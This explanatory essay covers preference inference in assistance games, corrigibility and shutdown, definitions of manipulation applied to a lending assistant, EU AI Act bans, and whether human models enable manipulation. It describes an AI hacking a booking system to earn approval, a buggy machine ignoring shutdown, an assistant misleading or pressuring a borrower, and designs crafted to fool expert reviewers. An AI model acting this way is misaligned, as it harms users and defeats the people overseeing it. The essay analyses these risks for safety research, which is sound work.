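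Suppose the assistant doesn't know whether the borrower cares more about a loan's total cost or its monthly payment, and considers both equally likely. The borrower has taken out three loans, each time choosing the one with the lowest monthly payment. The assistant assumes that someone who cared more about the monthly payment would choose that loan 80% of the time, and someone who cared more about total cost would choose it 20% of the time. Each choice therefore multiplies the odds that the borrower cares more about the monthly payment by four. After three choices the odds are 64 to 1, a probability of about 0.985, so the assistant recommends the loan with the lowest monthly payment without asking.

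But perhaps the borrower looked only at the monthly payment because the advertisements printed it in the largest type, and would have chosen these loans 80% of the time whatever they cared about. In that case the three choices are no evidence of what the borrower cares about, and p should still be 0.5. The assistant expects its recommendation to be worth 9.7, but the recommendation's true average value is 0, and asking would have been worth 9.

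Anca Dragan worked on the original assistance game and now works on AI safety at Google DeepMind. In her talk *Implications of Human Model Misspecification for Alignment* (2024), she recommends that AI systems stay uncertain about what people want, so that they don't read too much into accidental patterns. She adds that this uncertainty doesn't help when people's feedback is systematically wrong. In one of her examples, a user asks for a table at a full restaurant, and the AI hacks the booking system and puts the user's name on someone else's reservation. The user sees only that they have a table, and gives a thumbs up.

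Misunderstanding a person's irrationality can harm a robot's inferences about them more than the irrationality itself does. *Human irrationality* (2021) compares a robot that knows what kind of mistakes a person makes with one that always assumes noisy rationality. Wrongly assuming noisy rationality hurt the inferences far more than differences between kinds of irrationality did. In one case, a short-sighted person walks to a nearby reward because they can't see a better one further away. The robot that assumes noisy rationality concludes that the distant reward can't be much better.

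The robot can also be wrong about what options a person had. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (2021) gives the example of a shopper who buys a product in flashy packaging because they have no way to judge the cheaper one on its merits. The robot wrongly concludes that they like flashy packaging. In the extreme case, the robot mistakes the person's choice for the worst one available and infers the opposite of what they value. An assistant could make a similar mistake about a borrower who took an expensive loan after every bank had turned them down.

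Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, ask how accurate the theory has to be. In the worst case, they prove, a tiny error about how people behave can lead to a huge error about what they value. But this requires a contrived human whose behaviour is odd in exactly the actions that the robot happens to observe. Under a milder condition they prove a reassuring limit:

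E‖θ̃ − θ\*‖² ≤ (2/c) · E[ D<sub>KL</sub>(π\* ‖ π̃) ]

The left side is the average squared error in the inferred values, where θ̃ is the robot's estimate and θ\* is the truth. On the right, D<sub>KL</sub> measures how much the person's real behaviour π\* differs from the behaviour π̃ that the robot's theory predicts, and c is a constant. The condition is roughly that if someone prefers chocolate to vanilla, making chocolate more valuable to them never leads them to switch to vanilla. Hong and colleagues tested this with ten people who steered a simulated spacecraft toward a landing pad. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash early. As the researchers moved the robot's theory closer to how the players really steered, the robot's estimate of where they wanted to land improved.

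This suggests that work on better human models is worthwhile. However, Hong and colleagues assume that under the right theory, people's choices identify a single set of values. This assumption fails for the borrower who would choose the same loans whatever they cared about. It is also unclear how anyone could find the right theory.

### What behaviour cannot reveal

*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) shows that behaviour alone isn't enough to infer what a person wants. It describes a person by a reward R, which is what the person wants, and a planner p, which turns those wants into actions and contains all the person's rationality and biases. The person's behaviour is then π = p(R).

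Suppose a machine already knows what the borrower would do in every possible situation. It could explain this behaviour by supposing that the borrower:

- wants nothing and follows fixed habits
- wants to do exactly what they do at each moment and always succeeds
- wants the opposite and always fails.

All of these explanations fit perfectly, so more observation can't rule any of them out.

Scientists often deal with this kind of problem by preferring the simplest explanation, a rule known as Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann prove that this rule doesn't help here. The three absurd explanations are among the simplest. Any sensible explanation also has an opposite that is about as simple, which reverses both what the person wants and how they pursue it.

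"Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents" argues, without a full proof, that a sensible explanation of a person's behavior is longer than the absurd ones because it has to describe each human bias in detail. For example, irrelevant digits from a social security number can change how much people will pay for something, and the effect seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. A machine could therefore predict a borrower's behavior perfectly and still be unable to determine whether they took out a ruinous loan by mistake or because they wanted it.

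The machine needs assumptions about what people are likely to want and what counts as a mistake, which Armstrong and Mindermann call normative assumptions. People must share many of these, since they often agree about when someone is acting irrationally. But American and Indian participants in one study explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways. Whoever chooses an assistant's assumptions is partly making a value judgement on its users' behalf.

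Language models have probably learned many of these assumptions from human writing. Dragan used to worry that a robot told to clean a room would sweep away a carefully built house of cards. Today, she says, Google's Gemini model would infer that the owner probably cares about it. But developers have no reliable way to turn this knowledge into the system's goal. In 2024, Dragan described asking a model about a plan to make people falsely believe they were happy. The model rejected the plan when she asked it to explain its answer, but approved it when she asked only for yes or no.

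Even correct assumptions don't guarantee that a helper will leave people in charge. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that if someone isn't fully rational, a machine that maximises what they want can do better by taking over their choices, perhaps with propaganda, drugs or even brain surgery. They acknowledge that their model doesn't yet capture mental integrity or self-determination, which are the main reasons to object.

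### Confidence that ends deference too soon

An off switch is most useful when the developers have made a mistake, but some mistakes also remove the machine's reason to obey it. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) gives an example in which a machine can take a safe action worth 1 or a risky one worth 2 if θ = 0 and −50 if θ = 1. The two values of θ are equally likely. In 10% of cases, a programmer has typed a plus sign instead of a minus sign, so when θ = 1 the machine assigns the risky action a value of 54 instead of −50.

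A machine with this error will take the risky action whatever the human says, because it calculates an expected payoff of either 2 or 54, and both are higher than the payoff from the safe action or shutting down. The error coincides with θ = 1 in 5% of cases, which causes an average loss of 2.5. The human can't gain that much even in the best case, so it would be better not to use the machine.

Adding a shutdown command makes no difference, because the faulty machine has no reason to follow it. If developers hard-wire the machine to obey the command, the human can earn 0.9 on average, but only if the machine can't avoid the situations in which the command works. Carey concludes that safety should rest on something small that developers can check, such as one verified module, rather than on all of the machine's beliefs being correct.

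*Human Control* (2023) lists conditions that guarantee a machine in an assistance game will respect a shutdown request. The human must never ask for an unnecessary shutdown, and the machine must know everything relevant that the human has seen. Few real users and assistants would meet both conditions. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) proves that no single reward can make an AI meet all five standard criteria for accepting correction in every situation within a broad class. In *The Oversight Game* (2025), an AI chooses at each step whether to act or ask, and it asks because of rewards it has learned rather than built-in doubt about what the human wants. This might keep an AI asking after it had become confident, but only if the learned rewards were right.

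### Assistants that learn what their users want

For years, researchers could solve assistance games only in toy settings with about ten possible goals. In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) built an assistance game in Minecraft, a video game in which players build things out of blocks. A person builds a house from a plan the assistant can't see, and the assistant has to work out what to build by watching them. There are more than 10<sup>400</sup> possible houses. The assistant uses one part of its neural network to guess the plan and another to predict what the person will do next, then searches for the most helpful action.

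With a simulated player, this assistant built about 26% of the house and cut the player's actions from 245 to 179. An assistant trained to imitate a human expert built only 3% and saved about four actions. Real players rated the new assistant 3.1 out of 5 for helpfulness, the imitator 1.7, and a human expert 4.0. They were impressed by how the new assistant learned from corrections, such as when a player broke one or two wrong blocks and it removed others like them.

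The experiment also supports the warning about wrong theories of people. Laidlaw and colleagues tried eight models of how humans play. Those that assumed players were close to rational predicted real players badly and built much faster than real players did. The most useful models combined planning with imitation of real players. Still, a Minecraft house is an easy goal to learn about because the player, unlike our borrower, has a complete plan, and every block is either right or wrong.

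Laidlaw and colleagues hope to train chatbots in a similar way. They argue that the usual training discourages questions, because raters judge one reply at a time and a clarifying question rarely looks like the best reply. In their proposal, one language model would play a user with a hidden task, the assistant would talk with it over many turns, and another model would judge whether the assistant had completed the task. The assistant would gain by asking good questions and gain less by fooling the user, since the judge would know the real task. But the assistant would learn to help simulated users, and any mistakes in how the models simulated them or judged success would carry over to how it helped real users.

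Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026), in *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, give the first efficient methods with a proven guarantee. A human and an assistant who start without a common language learn to work together over many rounds. In the long run, they earn at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of what the best possible pair of strategies would have earned. Halving the average shortfall from that level takes about 16 times as many rounds, or about four times as many if the two agree on a code beforehand. No efficient method can guarantee more than 63% unless a widely held belief in computer science is false. The human's wishes can change, but the guarantee doesn't cover changes that the assistant causes.

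A more direct way to get an assistant to ask questions is to reward it for learning about the user. *Enhancing Personalized Multi-Turn Dialogue with Curiosity Reward* (2025) describes a chatbot that earned an intrinsic reward as it became better at guessing what type of user it was talking to. In simulated lessons, it learned to ask about the user's type in its first turn, while a chatbot without the reward never learned to identify it. It also personalised its conversations better. This curiosity is limited, because the reward runs out once the chatbot knows the user's type. However, the developers decided in advance which facts about the user were worth learning, whereas a true helper would have to work that out for itself.

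Other researchers want assistants to learn each user's preferences in more detail. Gârbacea (2026), in *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences*, argues that current training serves an average user who may not exist. If 60% of raters like direct answers and 40% like careful caveats, the model learns to be direct with everyone. Gârbacea cites a benchmark on which personalised models did 15–30% better than others. She also wants assistants to ask when they are unsure what a user prefers.

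Personalisation makes some of the problems above worse, though. When developers average over thousands of people, some individual mistakes cancel out. An assistant that learns from one person may take that person's mistakes for their tastes, especially if it learns partly from how engaged they seem, as Gârbacea suggests. The borrower who always picks the lowest monthly payment would get more and more offers of that kind.

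Gârbacea also concedes that a model could use its knowledge of someone's values, biases and emotional vulnerabilities to write extremely persuasive messages. It could also gradually shift their preferences toward whatever suited the model's owner, while appearing to do what the person asked. Gârbacea replies that training everyone's assistant on majority preferences is manipulation too, because it pushes people to become alike. This reply is weak because a system that treats everyone the same can't target one person's vulnerabilities.

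Gârbacea's more practical answer is to limit what assistants may personalise. They could adapt their style and tone freely, would need safeguards in emotionally charged situations, and could never adapt the facts. These limits would stop an assistant from telling the borrower a false interest rate, but they might not stop it from accurately describing a terrible loan in the tone the borrower finds most reassuring.

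## The difference between persuasion and manipulation

Philosophers disagree about what manipulation is, and the definition determines whether an accurate but soothing description of a terrible loan manipulates the borrower. The definition matters because almost anything a system does with its model of the user influences the user, and only some of that influence is objectionable.

### Four kinds of influence

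Suppose the borrower in the loan example owes $10,000 on credit cards at 22% interest and pays $400 a month. Those payments would clear the debt in just under three years and total about $13,500. The lender offers a $10,000 loan at 14% over seven years. The monthly payment would fall to about $187, but the borrower would pay about $15,700 in total, or $2,200 more.

Rational persuasion changes people's minds by giving them reasons that they can inspect and reject, as Simon (2026) writes in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*. An assistant would be persuading the borrower rationally if it showed them both totals and argued that a lower monthly payment was worth the extra cost.

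Deception is an attempt to make someone believe something the deceiver thinks is false. It doesn't require a false statement. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of keeping someone off a plane by telling them about real crashes. An assistant could similarly mention the loan's lower interest rate and let the borrower conclude that the loan costs less.

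Coercion leaves a person with only one acceptable option. A lender would be coercing the borrower if it threatened to send their chat history to their employer unless they signed. The borrower might reason well and still sign, whereas manipulation interferes with the reasoning.

Most writers distinguish manipulation from both rational persuasion and coercion, but they differ on what "persuasion" covers. *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues, 2024) uses the word for both rational persuasion and manipulation, and treats deception as a form of manipulation. Persuasion trials measure how far a conversation moves people's opinions, and a large shift could come from good arguments or from manipulation.

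### What each philosophical account misses

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, substantially updated March 2026) sorts most definitions of manipulation into three groups, which treat it as bypassing reason, as trickery, or as pressure.

Subliminal advertising would clearly bypass reason if it worked as people imagine. Ordinary manipulation rarely bypasses reason so completely, so many writers require only that the influence be hidden. Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum define manipulation as influence that people aren't conscious of and couldn't easily become conscious of. AI researchers often use similar definitions. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026), for instance, defines AI manipulation as covertly steering a user toward an objective that is hidden from them. But a teenager who nags a parent for a new phone hides nothing,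 and many people would still call the nagging manipulative. A definition that counted every non-rational influence as manipulation would cover the nagging, but it would also cover graphic warnings about smoking and dressing up for a job interview.

On the trickery account, a manipulator tries to put someone in a faulty mental state. Noggle's *Manipulative Actions* (1996) counts a belief as faulty if it is false, an emotion if it doesn't suit the situation, and attention if it dwells on something less relevant. Iago, for example, fills Othello with false beliefs and baseless jealousy. Nagging is a counterexample to this account too, because a parent who gives in may have no false beliefs or unsuitable feelings. Philosophers also disagree about whether the manipulator has to think the mental state is faulty or whether it has to be faulty in fact. An assistant that sincerely miscalculates the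 cost of a loan could count as manipulative only on the second view.

On the pressure account, a manipulator makes refusing unpleasant, but not so unpleasant that it would be unreasonable to refuse. In one example, a physician makes it clear that he will be upset if a patient refuses a drug. The patient isn't convinced, but takes it to stay on good terms. This account explains nagging and emotional blackmail, but not misdirection like Iago's, which need not involve any pressure. Most of its supporters accept this, and claim only that pressure is one form of manipulation.

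Several philosophers have tried to cover all these cases. Joel Rudinow defines manipulation as deception or playing on a supposed weakness, but doesn't explain what the two have in common. Noggle has since proposed that all manipulation works by causing mistakes, including the mistake of acting against one's own better judgement. Shlomo Cohen thinks no strict definition will work, and that influences can only resemble the clear cases to different degrees.

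Michael Klenk's proposal is the easiest to apply to AI because it doesn't require malice. In his view, a manipulator chooses a way to influence someone without caring whether it reveals real reasons to them. An assistant trained only to get contracts signed would use whatever message worked, so by his standard it would be manipulative even when that message was a good argument.

### Incentive, intent, covertness and harm

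Carroll and colleagues study manipulation that AI systems learn without their designers intending it. They characterize it by four features, each hard to define or measure.

A system has an incentive to influence people if doing so increases its reward in training. Researchers can look for incentives by drawing the chain of causes from the system's actions to its reward. For an assistant that earns its reward from signatures, one chain is:

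message → borrower's fear → signature → reward

The system's action affects its reward through the borrower's fear, so the system has an incentive to control that fear. It may not act on this incentive, perhaps because it had too little training to discover that fear increases its reward. Examining the reward also won't reveal every source of manipulation, since language models can learn manipulative behaviour by imitating novels and web pages. And a system may not represent people's beliefs and preferences separately, which makes it hard to know what to put in the diagram.

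Carroll and colleagues say that a system intends an influence if people can understand the system as reasoning or planning about how that influence affects its objective. This separates a pattern of manipulation from an accident, such as a randomly chosen message that frightens one borrower. A researcher could test for intent by changing which messages work. If frightening messages stopped producing signatures and the assistant switched to flattery, that would suggest planning. However, researchers disagree about what counts as planning, and they can't easily read a language model's predictions about people. Human intent is unclear too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a woman, Joan, who gives lavish presents to relatives who neglect her. She seems to be trying to make them feel guilty, although she doesn't consciously intend to.

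Covertness is the degree to which a person is unaware of how a system is trying to change them. Carroll and colleagues think manipulation probably requires it. They call an influence persuasion if people know about it and agree to it, and coercion if people know about it but don't agree. By this definition, a child's nagging would be coercion, which seems wrong when the parent can easily refuse.

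It is also unclear what a person has to know for an influence not to be covert. The borrower may know that they are talking to an AI, but not what its developers rewarded or which of the borrower's own messages shaped its reply. Asking people whether they noticed an influence can itself suggest the answer. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023) treats covertness as a good proxy for manipulation, but warns that relying on it can backfire.

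Deciding whether an influence did harm requires estimating how the person would have fared without it. Comparing them with how they used to be isn't enough, because people change anyway, often for the better. Some influence does good even though it arguably bypasses reason. For example, more people register as organ donors when the form makes donation the default, partly because changing a default takes effort. But if the definition left out harm and counted all intentional influence as manipulation, a maths tutor would be manipulating students whenever it set out to give them confidence. Any line between harmful and harmless changes therefore involves a value judgement.

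### Classifying influence by its method

El-Sayed and colleagues avoid some of these difficulties by focusing on a system's output. They call output manipulative if it is likely to change people's behaviour, beliefs or preferences by exploiting cognitive biases or misrepresenting information, in ways likely to damage their decision-making. A reviewer could check a transcript for this without knowing the system's intentions or what happened to the borrower afterwards.

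They distinguish process harm, where the way someone is persuaded damages their ability to decide, from outcome harm, which comes from the result of the persuasion. A borrower who is tricked into taking a good loan suffers only process harm, while someone who develops an eating disorder after hearing sound arguments for a healthier diet suffers only outcome harm.

El-Sayed and colleagues rank six mechanisms by their risk of process harm. Deception ranks highest, along with manipulative strategies such as threats and fearmongering. Human-like behaviour, building trust and altering how choices appear rank in the middle. Personalisation ranks lowest, because choosing reasons that suit someone does not by itself impair their judgement.

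This ranking understates the risk from user models, because personalisation can also make the other mechanisms more effective. El-Sayed and colleagues give the example of fearmongering aimed at an anxious person. They also admit that persuasion and manipulation are hard to separate in practice. A fitness coach, for example, may cite good evidence and shame a client about their body in the same conversation.

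### Five uses of the same user model

Suppose the lender's assistant has inferred that the borrower gets lost in percentages, cares most about the monthly payment, dreads debt collectors and makes hasty decisions after a bad night. It could use this model to:

- explain the loan in dollars, including the extra $2,200
- open with the lower monthly payment, because that true fact will weigh most, and give the total cost further down
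- leave out the total cost
- send a complete and accurate offer at 2 a.m. on a sleepless night
- describe vividly what debt collectors might do.

The accounts classify these uses differently:

| Use of the model | Hidden influence | Trickery | Pressure | El-Sayed and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simplifying | No | No | No | Low risk |
| Choosing the weightiest fact | Yes, if the borrower can't tell why it comes first | Only if it distracts from something more relevant | No | Low or intermediate risk |
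| Leaving out the cost | Yes | Yes | No | Intermediate or high risk |
| Timing the offer | Yes | Doubtful | Doubtful | Not a listed mechanism |
| Stirring fear | Not if the borrower notices | Only if the fear is excessive | Doubtful | High risk |

Simplifying is the easiest case to judge. El-Sayed and colleagues say that arguments in language the listener can't understand don't count as rational persuasion. A lender that quoted only percentages to this borrower might therefore treat them worse than one that used the model to explain the loan clearly.

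When the assistant picks the most important fact, the same words can be good advice or manipulation, depending on why it chose them. If the borrower is about to miss a $400 payment, the monthly figure matters most and a good adviser would start with it. An assistant rewarded for signatures would start with it too, but it would do the same for a borrower who could easily afford $400. On Klenk's view, the assistant is manipulative because it is indifferent to the borrower's reasons. An auditor couldn't detect this from a single transcript and would have to compare what the assistant tells borrowers in different circumstances.

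Views come closest to agreement on leaving out the total cost. A borrower who hears only about a lower rate and payment will probably conclude that the loan is cheaper. How serious El-Sayed and colleagues would consider this depends on whether it counts as deception or as cherry-picking, which they group with other changes to how choices appear.

The accounts disagree most about timing. The offer is true and complete, and it has no deadline. A supporter of the trickery account could argue that exhaustion leads people to form intentions that don't reflect their values, but the assistant did not cause the exhaustion. Rudinow's definition fits better, because the assistant plays on a weakness. El-Sayed and colleagues mention timing only as a circumstance that can make people easier to persuade, so their ranking leaves it out. This is a serious gap, because a system that can predict when someone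 will be most vulnerable can exploit those moments without saying anything false.

The borrower will probably notice if the assistant frightens them, so fear isn't a clear case of hidden influence. On the trickery account, whether the assistant is manipulating them depends on how likely the collectors are to sue. If a lawsuit is likely, an accurate warning resembles a graphic picture on a cigarette packet. If it's unlikely, the assistant is exaggerating the danger. The pressure account fits poorly, because the assistant describes a threat from someone else and doesn't itself make refusing any worse for the borrower.

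### When influence is true, welcome and beneficial

Suppose the borrower would be better off with the loan, because they will soon start missing payments without it. The assistant sends an accurate offer at 2 a.m. because it predicts that they would put off the decision in daylight. This can still be manipulation, even if the borrower is grateful after signing.

Telling the truth is not enough to rule out manipulation. A surgeon who describes a 90% survival rate will persuade more patients than one who describes a 10% death rate, although the facts are the same. Benefiting the person is not enough either. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a man who manipulates a friend out of returning to an abusive partner. This seems justified overall, but helping her without manipulation would have been better. Massimo Renzo argues that even a manipulator who wants someone to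 reach their own goal denies them the choice of whether and how to pursue it.

Sarah Buss argues that manipulation doesn't take away people's autonomy, since they still make their own choices, and that it is often harmless and even valuable in romance. Cohen takes a similar view of the tact that smooths over awkward conversations. These arguments make it doubtful that manipulation is always wrong, but they don't show that the 2 a.m. offer isn't manipulation. They also apply less well to lending than to romance. Patricia Greenspan suggests that manipulation is wrong when it breaks the terms of a relationship, and a borrower who asks for advice expects the adviser not to exploit their insomnia.

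The borrower's gratitude is also weaker evidence than it seems, because they welcomed the loan without knowing how the assistant had timed the offer. Alan Strudler suggests that manipulation works only because the person is unaware of how it works. One could therefore ask whether the influence would still work if the borrower were told about it. An explanation like "we are writing now because you are more likely to agree when you are tired" would probably ruin the offer, while "we are using dollars because percentages seemed unclear" would not. The borrower should know what the assistant is encouraging them to do, who benefits, and which facts about them it is using, but they don't have to understand neural networks.

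Knowing about the influence isn't always enough, because fear and nagging can work even on people who know what is happening. In those cases the person should also endorse the method, preferably in advance and while calm. For example, someone who is calm in the morning might ask an assistant to nag them whenever they are about to borrow money at night.

Carroll and colleagues suggest asking people in advance how they want a system to influence them, for example how much time they would like to spend on Facebook next month, and asking afterwards whether they approve of how they have changed. The later answers are weaker evidence, because a system that changes what people want may also cause them to approve of the change. A company may also ignore answers that would cost it money.

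### What European law prohibits

*Article 5* of the EU AI Act contains two bans that are relevant here. The ban on harmful manipulation applies only if all of these conditions hold, as the German regulator sets out in the Bundesnetzagentur's *Prohibited practices*:

1. Someone puts an AI system on the market, puts it into service or uses it.
2. The system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
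3. The techniques have the aim or effect of materially distorting people's behaviour. The Act specifies that they do so by appreciably impairing people's ability to make an informed decision.
4. This causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to.

The other ban covers systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation. It also applies only if the system materially distorts behaviour and causes, or is likely to cause, significant harm, but the system doesn't have to use a manipulative technique.

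The European Commission published guidelines on these bans in February 2025. *Prohibited AI practices* (Radel-Cormann, 2025) notes that they are not binding. According to the law firm DLA Piper (2025), the guidelines do not require a human to have intended the manipulation, even though the Act says "purposefully". A system that learned to manipulate by itself could therefore fall under the bans. The guidelines allow "lawful persuasion", which may appeal to emotions as well as reason, but the system's objectives and how it works must be explained. They also say that personalised advertising is "not inherently manipulative" (Inside Privacy, *European Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices*).

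Explaining the loan in dollars would clearly be lawful. Leaving out the total cost could count as a deceptive technique. The 2 a.m. offer might break the ban on exploiting vulnerabilities if a regulator treated the borrower's debts as a specific economic situation, but sleeplessness alone would probably not qualify. For either violation, the regulator would also have to find significant harm, and an extra $2,200 over seven years might not be enough. The beneficial version of the 2 a.m. offer would probably be legal, even though it would count as manipulation under several philosophical accounts.

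Both bans have applied since 2 February 2025, and fines for breaking Article 5 can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's annual worldwide turnover (Pingen, 2025). *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (European Union, 2026) amended the article in July 2026 but did not roll back anything already in force, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI*. It added bans on AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their consent, and these took effect on 2 December. The new bans can apply to a provider that never intended its system to produce such material, if the output was reasonably foreseeable and the provider lacked adequate safeguards. The manipulation ban has no similar test of whether a provider took enough care.

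## Whether an accurate model of people makes manipulation more likely

The lender's assistant could manipulate the borrower only because it had guessed right about what confused and frightened them. This suggests a simple precaution of building AI systems that know as little about people as possible. Ramana Kumar and Scott Garrabrant made the case for it in *Thoughts on Human Models* (2019), though they didn't consider their argument decisive. They wanted researchers to work on safe systems without human models as well as systems with them, because almost all practical safety work assumed that a system would model people.

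Their argument has three main premises:

1. A human model makes people's checks on a system less independent.
2. It makes errors in the system more dangerous.
3. A system that models people accurately is close to one that manipulates them.

### When the system knows its judges

Kumar and Garrabrant imagine an AI that designs a mass transit system for a new city. The city first runs the AI on invented data, and human experts review the result. The design seems sensible and comes with supporting figures and arguments. How much the experts should trust the design depends partly on whether the AI has a model of what experts like to see.

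Suppose the AI produces 100 designs, of which 20 are good. The experts approve 90% of the good designs and 10% of the bad ones, or 18 good and 8 bad. An approved design is therefore good with probability 18/26, or 0.69. Now suppose the AI has learned enough about the experts to make 60% of its bad designs look good to them. They approve the same 18 good designs but 48 bad ones, so the probability falls to 18/66, or 0.27, which is only slightly higher than the 0.20 for a design picked at random. Even if the AI also made every good design look good, the probability would reach only 0.29.

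Kumar and Garrabrant compare this to an exam. A student's score reflects how well they know the material if they studied it, but if they studied only past papers, it reflects how good they are at passing the exam, and a higher score is then weaker evidence that they know the material.

A test that didn't depend on human judgement would help much more than a second panel of experts, who would add little if they had the same weaknesses. If a traffic simulation passed 90% of the good designs that the experts had approved and 10% of the bad ones, a design that passed both checks would have a 77% chance of being good.

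The fall from 0.69 to 0.27 assumes that the AI uses its knowledge of the experts to get bad designs approved. Knowledge alone wouldn't cause this. Something, such as training that rewards approval, would also have to select designs for approval instead of quality. Kumar and Garrabrant expect trouble to the extent that a bad design that looks good is easier to produce than a good one. A perfect model of what people want would include their wish not to be fooled, but the city would then be relying on the AI to have learned that preference and to act on it.

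An AI without a model of people can cause a weaker form of the same problem. If engineers repair the AI each time the experts spot a flaw, the remaining flaws will be the ones the experts can't spot. But this selection happens only once per round of repairs, while an AI that models its judges can select for their approval throughout its search.

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, agreed in comments on the essay that making checks less independent increases the risk, but he thought it mattered far more to build a system that usually does the right thing in the first place. The transit example shows when he would be right. If understanding people also raised the share of good designs from 20% to 60%, the experts would approve 54 good designs and 24 bad ones, and an approved design would again be good with probability 0.69. The city would have three times as many approved designs, both good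 and bad.

### Errors that make use of what a system knows

The second premise concerns mistakes in building a system. A bug can change how a system's knowledge affects what it does. Suppose a programmer types a plus instead of a minus, as in Carey's example. An AI meant to solve as many puzzles as possible would avoid solving them, which is useless but fairly harmless. An AI meant to give people what they value would work out what they value and do the opposite. Kumar and Garrabrant argue that the very worst outcomes require detailed information about people, so a system without that information is less likely to cause them.

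If an AI accurately shares people's values, an outsider could also try to control it by threatening what they care about. Kumar and Garrabrant add two worries that are more speculative. A sufficiently detailed model of a person might itself be able to suffer. And because people pursue goals, a system built to predict them might develop parts that pursue goals of their own, although Kumar and Garrabrant think this adds little risk.

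Shah was unconvinced by most of this. He thought the reversed sign would be a serious danger only if developers installed a fixed formula for human values that they could never correct, and he didn't expect anyone to build advanced AI that way. He also thought an AI would be open to threats only if it shared people's values, and he would much rather have such an AI than one that nobody could threaten because it didn't care. But he accepted the essay's point about manipulation. An AI trying to get past its developers' security, or to hide its plans from them, would find this much easier if it could predict what they would overlook.

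### What "close to manipulation" means

Kumar and Garrabrant write that human modelling is "very close to human manipulation in design space", the space of all possible versions of a system, where similar versions lie near one another. Developers who make a mistake will end up with a system similar to the one they intended, so they should want similar systems to be safe too.

The neighbours can be very close. Suppose a loan assistant can send one of two messages, and predicts their effects as follows (the numbers are invented):

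| Message | Chance that the borrower understands the full cost | Chance that the borrower signs |
|---|---|---|
| Monthly payments and total costs | 90% | 30% |
| The lower monthly payment only | 20% | 70% |

An assistant that aims to inform the borrower sends the first message, and one that aims for a signature sends the second. Both assistants have the same user model and search through the same messages, but they maximise different columns. An assistant that couldn't predict either column would inform or mislead the borrower only by luck.

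One commenter on the essay thought the argument from closeness sounded like magical thinking. The commenter imagined a data scientist at a police department training a simple statistical model to predict which crimes will never be solved, so that detectives can spend their time on the others. The commenter asked whether the department should really drop the project because the model is too close to one that tries to commit the perfect crime.

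The objection is right that two systems can share knowledge without behaving alike. The police model takes in the details of a case and returns the probability that detectives will solve it. It doesn't choose actions, so no small bug could make it commit burglary. But a burglar with access to it could enter a dozen possible break-ins and pick the one detectives were least likely to solve. The prediction becomes dangerous when someone combines it with a search over actions and a bad goal. A chatbot already chooses its words, and its training has shaped how it chooses them, so it is much closer to manipulation than the police model is to burglary.

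In a 2021 conversation with Shah, Garrabrant said he was now more worried that overseers would be unable to tell whether a system was modelling people or manipulating them. His main concern had been that a system might slip from the first into the second, and he still thought the two were close in that sense. He said that with enough research, people might learn to look inside an AI and distinguish thoughts about physics from thoughts about people. But he saw no hope of distinguishing legitimate thoughts about people from manipulative ones in an AI much smarter than its overseers.

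This argument is stronger than the one in the essay. If an AI is supposed to think only about transistors, any sign that it is thinking about its overseers is a warning. An assistant that advises people on their debts has to think about them to do its job, so the same sign is not a warning. An inspector might find the same predictions inside both loan assistants about what the borrower would understand and whether they would sign. The inspector would then have to find out what each assistant did with those predictions, which is harder than detecting them.

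### Why overseers may need a system that knows them

Shah's main reply was that avoiding human models would also rule out much of the supervision that could make AI safe. Overseers can judge a system by its results alone, such as whether a new transistor works, and these results reveal little about people. But a system can get good results through dangerous reasoning, so both men thought it would be risky not to judge the reasoning too. A system trained on people's opinions of its reasoning will learn something about how people think and what they approve of. Supervision meant to prevent manipulation therefore gives the system some of the knowledge it would need to manipulate people.

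How much judging an AI's reasoning adds to its information about people depends on the AI's task. Shah guessed, with numbers he said he had made up, that it might give a physics system ten times as much information about people. It might add 1% for a sales or marketing system, which would need to know a lot about people anyway. He therefore sees some value in steering AI toward physics and engineering and away from sales and marketing.

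He also doubted that an AI's ignorance of people would keep them safe for long. A science AI only somewhat smarter than humans probably couldn't trick them if it had never learned how they think. But a far more capable one might seek more resources, which would give it a reason to study the people who controlled them. It could learn fast, and nobody would have taught it to treat those people well.

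Neither Garrabrant nor Shah thought that AI without human models was likely to be enough. Garrabrant wanted some researchers to pursue it because he was also pessimistic about human supervision, and because the two approaches could fail for different reasons. Shah thought that a plan based on human supervision was more than a hundred times as likely to work as one that avoided human models.

### What is left of the proposal

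An AI that doesn't model people is also hard to use. People describe what they want vaguely, and a system that understands them can fill in the rest. Without that understanding, someone has to specify each task exactly, and Kumar and Garrabrant accept that exact specifications usually leave out things people care about. A transit system is for passengers, so a designer that knew nothing about people would struggle even to understand the task. Abstract puzzles also contain a little information about whoever wrote them.

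Some useful systems need very little knowledge of people. Shah gave the example of AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. It is less clear how such systems could make other AI safer. When Steven Byrnes asked about this, Garrabrant had already suggested that they might help invent brain-scanning technology, but he had no other convincing explanation.

Kumar and Garrabrant advised researchers to decide early whether a design would use a human model because, in their view, a system should model people either very well or not at all. They noted that an AI trained in a computer-generated world was much less likely to develop a human model than one trained on human text and video. Developers of the leading chatbots train them on human text, so these systems acquire a human model before most of the training meant to make them safe.

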